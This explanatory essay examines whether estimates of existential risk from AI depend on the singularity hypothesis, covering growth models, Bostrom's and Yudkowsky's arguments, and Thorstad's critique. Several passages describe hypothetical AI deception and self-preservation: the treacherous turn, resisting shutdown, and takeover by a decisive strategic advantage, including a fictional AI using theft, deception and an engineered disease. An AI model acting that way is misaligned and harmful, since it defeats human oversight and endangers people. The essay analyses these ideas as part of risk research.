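# Do estimates of existential risk from AI depend on the singularity hypothesis?

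## The singularity hypothesis and what it means for a risk estimate to depend on it

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating, sustained rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans and history changes discontinuously. The period of accelerating growth is called the intelligence explosion. Writers on AI have long connected this idea with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, including permanent loss of control over its own future. Some of them put the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe at 10% or higher, and a few think it is close to certain. Writers disagree about how much lower these estimates would be without an intelligence explosion.

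David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the best-known case for worrying about existential risk from AI relies on the singularity hypothesis and would be in trouble without it. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, traces that case to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety as a field, and argues that the growth the hypothesis assumes lacks support. His claim is narrower than it sometimes sounds, since he grants that Joseph Carlsmith and others have built arguments meant to work without the hypothesis, though he thinks those arguments have more to prove. Luuk (2026), another critic, goes further in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* and calls the hypothesis "foundational to AI safety discourse". Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on it. In *Will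 AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his co-author Nate Soares write that a very fast self-improving AI is "decently likely" but that their argument doesn't need one. Collier (2025), who shares the general worry about superintelligent AI, doesn't accept that denial in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book.

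### From Good's argument to a definition

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, often cited as 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than humans can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.

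Strictly, the premises establish only that one better machine would be built. An explosion also requires that this step repeat and that the gains not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 50% more capable, and each later generation adds half as much as the one before it. Every machine then designs a better one, but none ever reaches twice the capability of the first. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore depends on an unstated assumption about how quickly the gains shrink, and most of the later dispute concerns that assumption.

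Thorstad takes the form of his definition from a 2012 volume on singularity hypotheses edited by Amnon Eden and others. A singularity hypothesis, on this definition, is the claim that a specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will produce a discontinuity in human history. Authors have chosen very different quantities. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, lists intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic growth and the rate at which energy flows through a system of given mass. It is also possible to accept the acceleration without the discontinuity. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but sees no reason to count its arrival as a bigger break than earlier jumps in complexity.

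In Thorstad's version of the hypothesis, the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents. It grows through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. For the discontinuity, he looks at how far advocates expect this process to go. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. It isn't obvious what "a thousand times more intelligent" would mean, and Thorstad says that claims of this size need a clearer notion of intelligence than they usually come with. But he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that AI may approach the human level, and objects instead to the claims about growth.

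### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from a standard equation that covers the main kinds of growth. Write $A$ for the capability of AI systems and $k$ for a constant:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

If $p = 0$, capability rises by the same amount every year, and growth is linear. If $p = 1$, the yearly gain is proportional to the current level, and growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If $p$ is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic: each doubling takes less time than the last, and capability approaches infinity at a finite date.

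Suppose that intelligence first doubles in two years. A thousandfold gain then takes almost 2,000 years if growth is linear, about twenty if it is exponential, and slightly less than four if it is hyperbolic with $p = 2$. In the hyperbolic case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. Thorstad calculates that exponential growth of 2% a year takes almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold gain. He also cites a much faster model of Bostrom's, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18.

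Exponential growth is "accelerating" in absolute terms, since the yearly gain keeps getting larger, but not in relative terms, since going from 1 to 2 is the same percentage change as going from 2 to 4. Thorstad's definition includes "prolonged exponential or even hyperbolic growth", though he adds that exponential growth is often too slow to look like an explosion and that most advocates have something faster in mind.

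The objection that nothing real becomes infinite rules out one family of growth curves, those with a vertical asymptote, but leaves the singularity hypothesis largely intact. Hardly anyone who uses hyperbolic models expects the infinity to happen. The asymptote marks a date before which some factor missing from the model has to take over, and a hyperbola that fits well over several orders of magnitude would already be a successful description. Growth can also be faster than exponential without having a vertical asymptote. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example $dA/dt = A \log A$, where capability outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date.

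The requirement of sustained growth is harder to meet. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known hyperbolic model fitted to the trend gave an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad uses the case as a warning and cites projections in which population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. An advocate of the singularity hypothesis has to show that fast growth will continue across several orders of magnitude, and a fast start is weak evidence of that.

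### Four claims that people run together

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, introduces "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as terms for machine intelligence surpassing human intelligence. Many people use the terms interchangeably, as Collier did in a review. She acknowledged this in a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review, explaining that earlier drafts had kept the terms apart and that the most extreme formulation, which she published, wasn't accurate. The terms cover at least four claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

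The most modest claim is that AI will do much of the work of AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts this as recursive self-improvement, a term it uses broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost everything, cases where progress only speeds up by some multiple, and cases where the gains die away. The early stages have already arrived, since AI systems help to write the code for new AI systems. This is a weak form of the loop Good described, and it leaves open whether each round of improvement yields more than the last.

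Another claim is that superintelligence will eventually exist. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, however it came about. Human-level AI, which can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled humans, is well below that. Human researchers with bigger computers might get from human-level AI to superintelligence over several decades, without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares say they need only this claim, that AI will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses us, whether quickly or slowly.

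Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and "fast" describes only how long that takes. Bostrom calls takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days and moderate if it lasts months or years, while Yudkowsky in 2008 wrote of weeks or less. Self-improvement is the usual explanation for the speed, as in the scenario in *Foom & Doom 1*, where a small team's unimpressive system becomes a superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. But other causes could produce the same speed. Bostrom considers the possibility that a single software insight is enough to take AI the whole way. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the human brain, which is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and otherwise much like it, and suggest that AI too might cross some threshold where a little more of the same makes a very large difference.

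The singularity hypothesis makes the strongest claims of the four about mechanism and scale. It implies that AI does AI research and that superintelligence arrives, but none of the other three implies it. It doesn't quite imply fast takeoff, because exponential growth that took twenty years to reach a thousand times the human level would meet Thorstad's definition but wouldn't be fast. A good argument against the hypothesis can therefore fail to rule out eventual superintelligence, and an AI company's announcement that its models now write most of its code doesn't establish the hypothesis.

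### A test for dependence

Let $C$ be the event that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and $S$ the singularity hypothesis. Anyone's probability of catastrophe splits into two parts:

$$P(C) = P(S)\,P(C \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(C \mid \text{not } S)$$

An estimate depends on the singularity hypothesis to the extent that it falls when we assume $S$ is false. The size of that fall is $P(C) - P(C \mid \text{not } S)$.

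Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, both estimate the existential risk from AI at 10%, and both give the singularity hypothesis a 20% chance of being true. Ann thinks an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous and that AI without one would be fairly safe. Ben thinks advanced AI is dangerous either way, and that an explosion would make it somewhat more so.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of $S$ | 20% | 20% |
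| Probability of catastrophe if $S$ is true | 40% | 14% |
| Probability of catastrophe if $S$ is false | 2.5% | 9% |
| Overall estimate | 10% | 10% |
| Overall estimate if $S$ falls to 5% | 4.4% | 9.3% |
| Overall estimate if $S$ is refuted | 2.5% | 9% |

Ann and Ben give the same estimate of existential risk from AI, but a decisive refutation of the singularity hypothesis would reduce Ann's by three quarters and Ben's by a tenth. Nobody could tell from the estimate alone whose depended more on the hypothesis.

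The row for 5% is there because philosophical arguments rarely refute anything outright. Thorstad went from calling the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", in the abstract of his 2022 working paper, to calling them "undersupported" in the published version, and an undersupported hypothesis can still be true. Rearranging the formula shows how much a partial loss of confidence matters:

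$$P(C) = P(C \mid \text{not } S) + P(S)\,\big[P(C \mid S) - P(C \mid \text{not } S)\big]$$

For each percentage point that the hypothesis loses in probability, Ann's risk estimate falls by 0.375 points and Ben's by 0.05. The formula also implies that refuting the hypothesis can't lower an estimate by more than the probability the hypothesis had. Somebody who puts the risk at 10% and $S$ at only 5% must therefore still put the risk above 5% after a refutation, whatever they believe about explosions. One can also accept that the risk depends on the hypothesis and deny that this settles much. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the singularity as the source of the risk and holds that so large a danger deserves discussion even if its probability is very low.

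The dependence can be negative, meaning that refuting $S$ would raise the estimate. Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." On a view like that, a world without an intelligence explosion might be more dangerous than a world with one.

"Not $S$" covers very different worlds. AI might stall below the human level, reach it and stop there, or gradually go on to superintelligence. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that half of the worlds without an explosion contain a slow superintelligence, and that AI in the other half is harmless. Ann's 2.5% then implies a 5% chance that slow superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and Ben's 9% implies an 18% chance. This disagreement is about what happens when very capable AI arrives gradually, so arguments about growth curves won't resolve it.

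People often ask whether an argument logically needs the singularity hypothesis as a premise, but the formula measures whether the risk estimate depends on it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists the intelligence explosion as one of several supports for the scenario in which AI acts against human interests, along with the difficulty of specifying what we want from an AI and the tendency of AI systems to adopt instrumental goals. Such an argument still holds without one of its supports, but the probability its proponent assigns to the scenario may fall sharply. For example, someone's argument may require only that superintelligence arrives, while they think an explosion is the one realistic way of getting it. Their estimate then depends almost entirely on $S$, even though $S$ isn't a premise of the argument. In other cases, a writer gives up $S$ as a premise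 and finds that another route leads to nearly the same estimate.

Whether an author relied on the hypothesis is a biographical question. Collier says that the intelligence explosion was essential to the story Yudkowsky and his colleagues told in the 2000s, and that the new book's fictional scenario relies heavily on fast takeoff. She may well be right about the history. But a person can come to a belief for one reason and later hold it for others, so the history is at most a hint about what $P(C \mid \text{not } S)$ should be.

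Collier's later comment comes closest to the test, although she varies whether there is a radical break between the first human-level AI and earlier systems, which needn't be an intelligence explosion. Without such a break, she writes, the book's case is "maybe plausible", but she can't see that it is certain. She would have agreed with a book that claimed only an unacceptably high chance that we might all die, so for her, only near-certainty of doom, not serious worry, depends on the break.

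## How fast growth works in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the fullest version of the classic argument. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) covers the growth step in more detail and sketches the rest. Both start from AI that improves itself so quickly that one project ends up far ahead of all the others. That project's AI then has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world against all opposition. The AI uses that advantage to create a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

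Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve problems that rival states can't, and Yudkowsky writes that a very fast takeoff is neither inevitably bad nor inevitably good. Their argument that the outcome could be dangerous depends on two premises about goals. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as power and self-preservation. If both are true, the AI in charge might well have a final goal unrelated to human welfare, and it would have reason to take the energy and matter that humans need to survive.

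In Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's argument, fast growth gives one project a lead over its rivals, turns manageable AI into overwhelming AI, and leaves people no time to notice and correct mistakes. Slower growth weakens all three parts of the argument, but some more than others.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

Yudkowsky explains the growth step using the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear chain reaction grows exponentially if $k$, the average number of new neutrons each neutron causes, is above one, and dies away if $k$ is below one. Fermi's reactor ran at a $k$ of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, which was slow enough to control only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had been enough to bring $k$ to 1.0006 on their own, the output would have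 doubled every tenth of a second.

For AI, the corresponding quantity is how much further a system improves when it applies its gains to its own design. If the returns are poor, improvement dies out. If they are just good enough, the result resembles a faster world economy, and people have, in Yudkowsky's words, "some chance to react". Only very high returns produce an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky offers the reactor as an illustration and says he is not arguing by analogy. In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving further. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on his takeoff chapter, explains that he expects a "crossover" point after which most of the effort comes from the AI itself.

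If growth is hyperbolic, a project with a small head start can get far ahead of rivals that follow the same growth curve. Suppose capability doubles in the first two years and would become infinite after four, and one project runs six months behind another. At the start, the leader is 12.5% more capable. Six months before the leader's capability would become infinite, it is twice as capable as its rival, and one week before, it is 27 times as capable. If capability instead grows exponentially, doubling every two years, a leader with the same six-month head start stays 19% ahead.

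Exponential growth can also produce a huge gap between projects if the doubling time is short compared with the leader's head start. With one doubling a month, a six-month head start puts the leader ahead by a factor of 64. With one doubling every two years, the same factor would require a head start of twelve years.

Yudkowsky imagines a case in which the nearest competitor is seven days behind, and a late spike in the leader's ability turns that short delay into a huge gap in ability. Bostrom looks at past technology races, such as the one for the atomic bomb, where the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. A takeoff of hours or days would probably be over before a second project began its own. Over decades, several projects would probably advance together, with none getting far enough ahead. Bostrom thinks a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, could go either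 way. Thorstad reports that Bostrom calls a fast *or moderate* takeoff highly likely, so a reader could accept that claim and still think a singleton is no more likely than not.

### Whether one system could pull ahead

The calculation assumes that the leader keeps its improvements to itself. This assumption was a large part of what the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about in a series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson accepts that growth could be fast. He has modelled an economy run by emulations of human brains and predicted that it would double in between a month and a year. But he rejects the idea that one system could outgrow everyone else. He thinks capability comes mostly from accumulating many pieces of knowledge and many tools, which projects trade and copy.

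Yudkowsky considers the objection that if knowledge brought increasing returns, the richest country would keep pulling further ahead of the second richest. He answers that knowledge spreads between countries. When he was writing, China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. But early humans did pull ahead of chimpanzees, who couldn't import better brains. The dispute is therefore about whether rival AI projects will be able to adopt each other's improvements, as countries can and species can't.

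Yudkowsky expected AI projects to be more like species, which share few improvements with one another. AI designs in 2013 were so different that improvements to one were of little use to another, and he thought leading projects might keep their results secret, as hedge funds do. Most importantly, he expected returns so large that other factors would hardly matter. For example, if one trick gave its finder superintelligence within five seconds, the runner-up wouldn't find it in the same five seconds. He admitted, however, that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared code, and that this had made Hanson's picture more credible to him. Most leading language models now use the same basic architecture, which supports Hanson's view, but the leading companies publish much less about their methods than they once did, which somewhat supports Yudkowsky's.

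Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project could get far enough ahead without an intelligence explosion. A leader can use what everyone else publishes while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it doesn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, as many people think. He admits that no single nation pulled ahead this way in the Industrial Revolution, when the few nations that gained enormous power kept each other in check. Secrecy can lengthen a lead, but when growth is slow, it has to add many years to make the lead decisive.

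### Overwhelming ability, and what Bostrom says of slower worlds

A large lead over other projects helps an AI take over the world only if the AI is also very capable. In Yudkowsky's fast scenario, the AI solves protein structure prediction, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise proteins to order, and uses the products to build molecular machinery. This plan requires that nobody else can do the same things or defend against them, but it doesn't require the AI to have become capable quickly. Protein structure prediction instead came from DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system that biologists everywhere now use.

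This kind of ability depends on how capable the opposition is. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but wouldn't be enough today. A superintelligence that arrives after decades of gradual progress faces people who have nearly superintelligent AI of their own, if that AI is on their side. The entry adds that an AI that couldn't dominate the world might still be able to destroy it, since domination may be much harder.

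Bostrom doesn't treat slower growth as safe, though he says a slow takeoff would give political institutions time to adapt and let people try different approaches in turn and train new experts. In a fast takeoff, it could be too late to act before anyone notices anything unusual. But he also devotes a chapter to worlds with many competing systems, where people can copy digital workers cheaply. Wages then fall below what a human needs to live on, and humans survive on capital or charity, if at all. Competition might eventually favour minds that enjoy nothing, leaving a very wealthy economy with nobody to benefit from it, which he calls a "Disneyland without children". He also thinks a singleton could still form later.

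Yudkowsky likewise expects a takeoff shared among many AI systems to leave humans out, since nobody can install a newly discovered algorithm in a human brain. He compares humans in such a world to countries that can stay poor indefinitely because their laws keep out foreign capital. With a single winner, everything depends on that AI's goals, whereas with many AIs, humans might get a millionth of the universe if one AI in a million cares about them, which he considers quite a lot. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore worry about takeoffs with or without a singleton, though their arguments lead to catastrophe much more directly with one.

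### Where the hostile goals come from

Speed contributes nothing to the truth of the premises about goals. An AI that took fifty years to become superintelligent would have the same reasons to avoid being switched off as one that took a week. (Thorstad has since attacked instrumental convergence as well, on separate grounds.)

Yudkowsky offers a proof by construction for orthogonality. If a system that can predict how many paperclips each action would produce is connected to something that carries out the action with the highest number, the result is an agent that pursues paperclips. The better its predictions are, the more powerful the agent will be. This shows at most that such an agent is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of defending that modest claim and then relying on a stronger one, that AI is likely to have bad goals.

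Yudkowsky fills this gap with a further premise, which he calls the complexity of value. He argues that human values can't be compressed into a simple instruction such as "make humans happy", so developers have to get many details right. Getting most of them right may not help, just as dialling nine-tenths of his phone number correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to him.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubts that this kind of reasoning tells us much about the AI people will actually build. In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he compares it to reasoning about aeroplanes from the number of possible designs. Most ways of arranging a plane's windows leave at least one of them open, but we shouldn't expect passengers to fly with open windows, because engineers don't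 pick designs at random. He also thinks that making AI capable and giving it suitable goals are partly the same job. A household robot that cleans efficiently but destroys the furniture is still unfinished, and nobody would sell it.

This criticism is much stronger if growth is gradual. Developers who release a long series of slightly better systems have to get the goals roughly right each time, and can learn from complaints. They can't correct a system this way if it goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a week. The criticism is also weaker for goals that only matter once an AI is powerful, since customers can't complain about behaviour they haven't seen.

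### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between its premises. They reduce the argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis). They think both are true if read charitably, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the claim about superintelligence, it means general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to a given end.

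Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help, they argue. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a being with much more general intelligence should be able to as well, which makes orthogonality look doubtful. But a purely instrumental intelligence seems too limited to be dangerous. A chess program, for example, represents only the board. To become a threat, it would have to consider things beyond the game, such as electricity supplies and human opponents, and an AI that can do this starts to look generally intelligent.

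Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary superintelligent Go program. Advocates of the argument expect the program to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and perhaps that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

The best reply is that the line isn't arbitrary, because the thoughts on one side of it all bear on whether the program wins. The program could have the other thoughts too. It could know that people consider bribery dishonourable, and write a good essay on why, without acting any differently. Yudkowsky's paperclip agent judges a proposed change to its goals as it judges everything else, by how many paperclips would result, so it rejects the change. On this view, an agent can reflect, but it does so with the values it already has.

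Müller and Cannon anticipate a version of this, on which an AI has moral insight but lacks the motivation to act on it. They answer that it needs its own defence and would replace the orthogonality thesis rather than rescue it. That seems right, but it weakens the argument for risk only slightly. The argument requires only that some AI we are likely to build might be unmoved by moral reasons, not that every intelligent being would be. Anyone who thinks understanding morality is enough to motivate an agent will still disagree. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that growing intelligence might bring better moral reasoning, but adds that the AI must have suitable moral motivation, which is the point in dispute.

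If the objection succeeded, it would apply just as much to a superintelligence that humans had built slowly as to one produced by an intelligence explosion. Müller and Cannon also grant that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage.

### No time to correct mistakes

Bostrom thinks people would be unable to find and fix an AI's wrong goals, mainly because of what he calls the treacherous turn. While an AI with bad goals is weak, it has a reason to behave well, because humans would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. Once it is strong enough to defeat them, it no longer has that reason. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence that the AI will behave well later.

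Adamczewski (2019) argues in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* that Bostrom's case rests on a discontinuous jump in the capabilities of one system. Without that jump, he thinks, Bostrom loses support for his arguments for a decisive strategic advantage and a treacherous turn, and for his claim that trial and error won't solve the problem. If AI improves gradually, some systems should try to deceive people before they are any good at it, and their failures would serve as a warning. Garfinkel similarly criticises the classic argument for its scenario of a "brain in a box" appearing in a world otherwise much like today's. The two critiques aren't independent, since Adamczewski says many of his ideas were originally Garfinkel's.

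A jump isn't quite the same as an intelligence explosion. A single insight could produce a jump without any self-improvement, and an explosion could in principle follow a smooth curve. But an explosion that lasted a few weeks would leave as little room for trial and error as a jump.

According to a summary posted in the comments under *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, people would probably see the problem early in a gradual takeoff, but they probably could not fix it easily. An AI with slightly wrong goals might be "aligned enough" to be useful while it was still weak, so people would keep using it even though they knew about the problem. Early warning would still help, because people who know about a problem can decide to act on it, but it would not guarantee that they fix it.

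Adamczewski found that by 2019 several writers had dropped the jump in AI capabilities from their arguments. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that if AI systems with the wrong goals spread through the economy, human values would gradually lose their influence, even if no single system ever took over. Their version depends on the gap between AI and humans, whereas a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best. Adamczewski notes that the newer arguments were much less detailed than Bostrom's, and that the writers seemed undecided about whether to call the outcome existential. The change could mean that people kept the conclusion and looked for new premises. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* mentions the more innocent possibility that readers had misunderstood the original arguments or that proponents had overemphasized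 some beliefs, in which case only the emphasis changed.

### The case in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and *The Problem* (2025) share the older tradition's conclusion but do not rely on fast growth in the same way. *The Problem* is an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and where Soares is president. It argues that human ability is not an upper limit for AI, that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such an AI would be lethally dangerous. The essay allows for an intelligence explosion, but none of these claims requires one, since the argument applies to superintelligence however it is developed.

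The argument doesn't depend on a singleton either, since several superintelligences with different goals could divide the world among themselves and leave nothing for humans. Even in the book's fictional scenario, which Collier thinks relies heavily on fast takeoff, the AI gains much of its power through theft, deception and an engineered disease before it makes itself superintelligent.

Yudkowsky and Soares replace the claim about speed with one about testing. Engineers can only study AI safely while it is too weak to kill everyone, but their methods have to work on AI that is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can bring back for repairs. However slowly AI improves, there has to be a first time that it is able to kill everyone, and a mistake at that point is permanent.

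This is a good argument that slow growth doesn't remove the danger, but a weaker one that slow growth makes little difference. If AI becomes only slightly more capable each month, the first dangerous system will closely resemble the ones engineers tested the month before. It may still differ in the one respect that matters, because the earlier systems had no chance of winning and so no reason to try. But systems misjudge their chances, and a slow takeoff would include many systems that could make this mistake. Researchers would also have longer to learn how to read an AI's goals from its internal workings instead of relying on its behaviour.

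The value of that extra time depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding a method that reliably gives AI the right goals. Their chance of success is 19% over two years and 88% over twenty, so the speed of takeoff matters a great deal. If the yearly chance is 0.5%, they have a 1% chance over two years and less than 10% over twenty, so they will probably fail either way. Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods are far from good enough, so they are almost certain of disaster even without an intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks the problem is difficult but within reach can accept every step of their argument about superintelligence and still think that most of the risk comes from superintelligence arriving too fast.

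## Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad circulated *Against the singularity hypothesis* as a working paper in 2022, and *Philosophical Studies* published it in 2024. Most earlier critics had either attacked the idea of general intelligence or denied that AI would reach the human level any time soon. Thorstad lets both points go and asks why anyone should expect growth to be so fast and to last so long. He gives five reasons for doubt:

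- Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as research goes on.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process.
- Physical limits and scarce resources eventually slow growth.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad takes these reasons to show that advocates of an intelligence explosion need strong arguments, not that an explosion is impossible. He thinks the two leading philosophical defences, by Chalmers and Bostrom, are too weak.

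Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, but he wants to know why we should believe growth would be fast enough to overcome them. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research institute Epoch AI, objected in the comments under Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper that hyperbolic growth can arise even when returns to innovation diminish strongly. Thorstad replied that "of course" diminishing returns aren't a decisive obstacle, since one can always assume faster growth to make up for them. A model in which an explosion happens is therefore not enough to answer him without evidence that its assumptions are true.

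### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls a claim "extraordinary" when it has a low prior probability, which is the probability we should give it before considering the particular arguments for it. Readers with different priors can agree about every argument for the singularity hypothesis and still disagree about how likely it is. Suppose someone finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A reader who started at 1% should move to about 9%, while a reader who started at 20% should move to about 71%.

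Thorstad gives the singularity hypothesis a very low prior, mainly because the growth it predicts would be so unusual. He writes that its falsity "should be uncontroversial", though he adds that others may disagree. RobertM, a commenter on Harris's summary, complained that it isn't clear what counterargument Thorstad would accept short of an actual intelligence explosion. That seems a little unfair, because evidence that each round of AI research was making the next one easier would count. But Thorstad doesn't say how much of it he would need.

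Another reply to Thorstad denies that accelerating growth is unusual. A commenter on an earlier *Summary* by Nicholas Kruus cites David Roodman's 2020 analysis, which suggests that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run. The commenter thinks this is among the more robust patterns in history, and that it is not extraordinary to predict that it will roughly continue. If it did, the commenter argues, a large increase in machine intelligence along the way would be "kind of boring rather than extraordinary".

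Thorstad rejected a similar appeal to history when Sevilla made it under Harris's summary. He replied that his paper is about a technological singularity, and that economists mostly regard an economic one as a fringe idea. He also thought it "deeply misleading" to say that accelerating growth had been the norm. He argued that economies have moved from slower to faster modes of growth, but that growth within each mode was at best exponential, with a constant percentage rate. Growth can be "accelerated" by a jump to a higher rate without continuing to accelerate.

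That last distinction is correct, and it rules out one of Sevilla's examples, China's growth of 10% a year or more in the 2000s, but not the long-run pattern. Suppose an economy takes a thousand years to double, then two hundred, then twenty. Growth could be exponential within each period and still have sped up over the whole record. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made much the same point in reply. Matthew Barnett added that economists generally see technological innovation as the main cause of long-run growth, so the two singularities are hard to separate.

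Roodman's work lowers the burden of proof, but probably by less than the commenter under Kruus's summary thinks. It shows that growth has accelerated across many doublings, which makes the general shape of the hypothesis less strange. But that acceleration was in economic output and took thousands of years. It also seems to have stopped, since the richest economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for more than a century. A common explanation is that richer societies used to have more children, who produced more ideas and wealth, and that they no longer do. Sevilla's argument assumes that AI would restart this loop, because people could spend economic output on more AI workers as they once spent it on more children. So the historical record supports renewed acceleration *if* AI can replace human labour in most useful tasks, including research. Someone who accepts that condition shouldn't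 start from a prior as low as Thorstad's.

Harris doubts that an economic explosion would by itself create a significant chance of extinction, because AI that can do most human jobs might still be unable to overpower us. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested an intermediate definition of the singularity hypothesis, in which the economy grows more than tenfold within a decade, or about 26% a year. He thought humans might remain "easily and robustly in control" in such a world.

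### Physical limits

Thorstad uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as an example of growth meeting physical limits. Packing transistors more tightly pushes more energy through the same area, which eventually overheats the circuits. New factories cost billions of dollars. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they are hard to make, and quantum effects begin to interfere with them. He expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles eventually. People may find ways around some of them, but growth will slow while they look.

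A reader commenting on Kruus's summary challenged the point about energy, arguing that energy costs haven't risen faster than computation. Thorstad answered that removing heat from chips is a well-known problem, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for an energy revolution just to reach human-level AI. They may both be right, because the energy needed per computation can fall every year while AI's total energy use keeps rising.

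Limits are hard to deny, but the argument needs an estimate of where they are. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on less power than a desktop computer uses. There is also little reason to think that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. In a comment on Harris's summary, RobertM argues that we must be close to the *stupidest* beings that could design something smarter than themselves, since our talent for science is a by-product of abilities that evolved for basic tool use and for dealing with one another. If he is right, AI could go far beyond human intelligence before reaching physical limits, although it might still stop well short of a thousand times the human level.

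In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) tries to locate the limits of self-improvement more exactly by asking what a system that makes predictions by Bayesian reasoning could improve by rewriting itself. It could make its calculations more accurate until they were exact, and it could find faster algorithms, up to the limit of its hardware. It couldn't intelligently improve its prior beliefs, because by definition these are whatever it hasn't learned from data. To get better data, it would have to interact with the world. He concludes that an AI can't get far by self-modification alone, and that people worried about AI should look instead at who controls data and hardware.

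The conclusion is reasonable for an AI isolated from the outside world. But the intelligence explosions that worry people usually involve AI that buys chips, runs experiments and collects data, and Benthall says that the difficulty of doing these things depends on the environment. He also doesn't say how high his limits on improvement are. His argument is the same whether an algorithm is 10% short of perfect or a million times too slow.

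### Exponential computing power, linear performance

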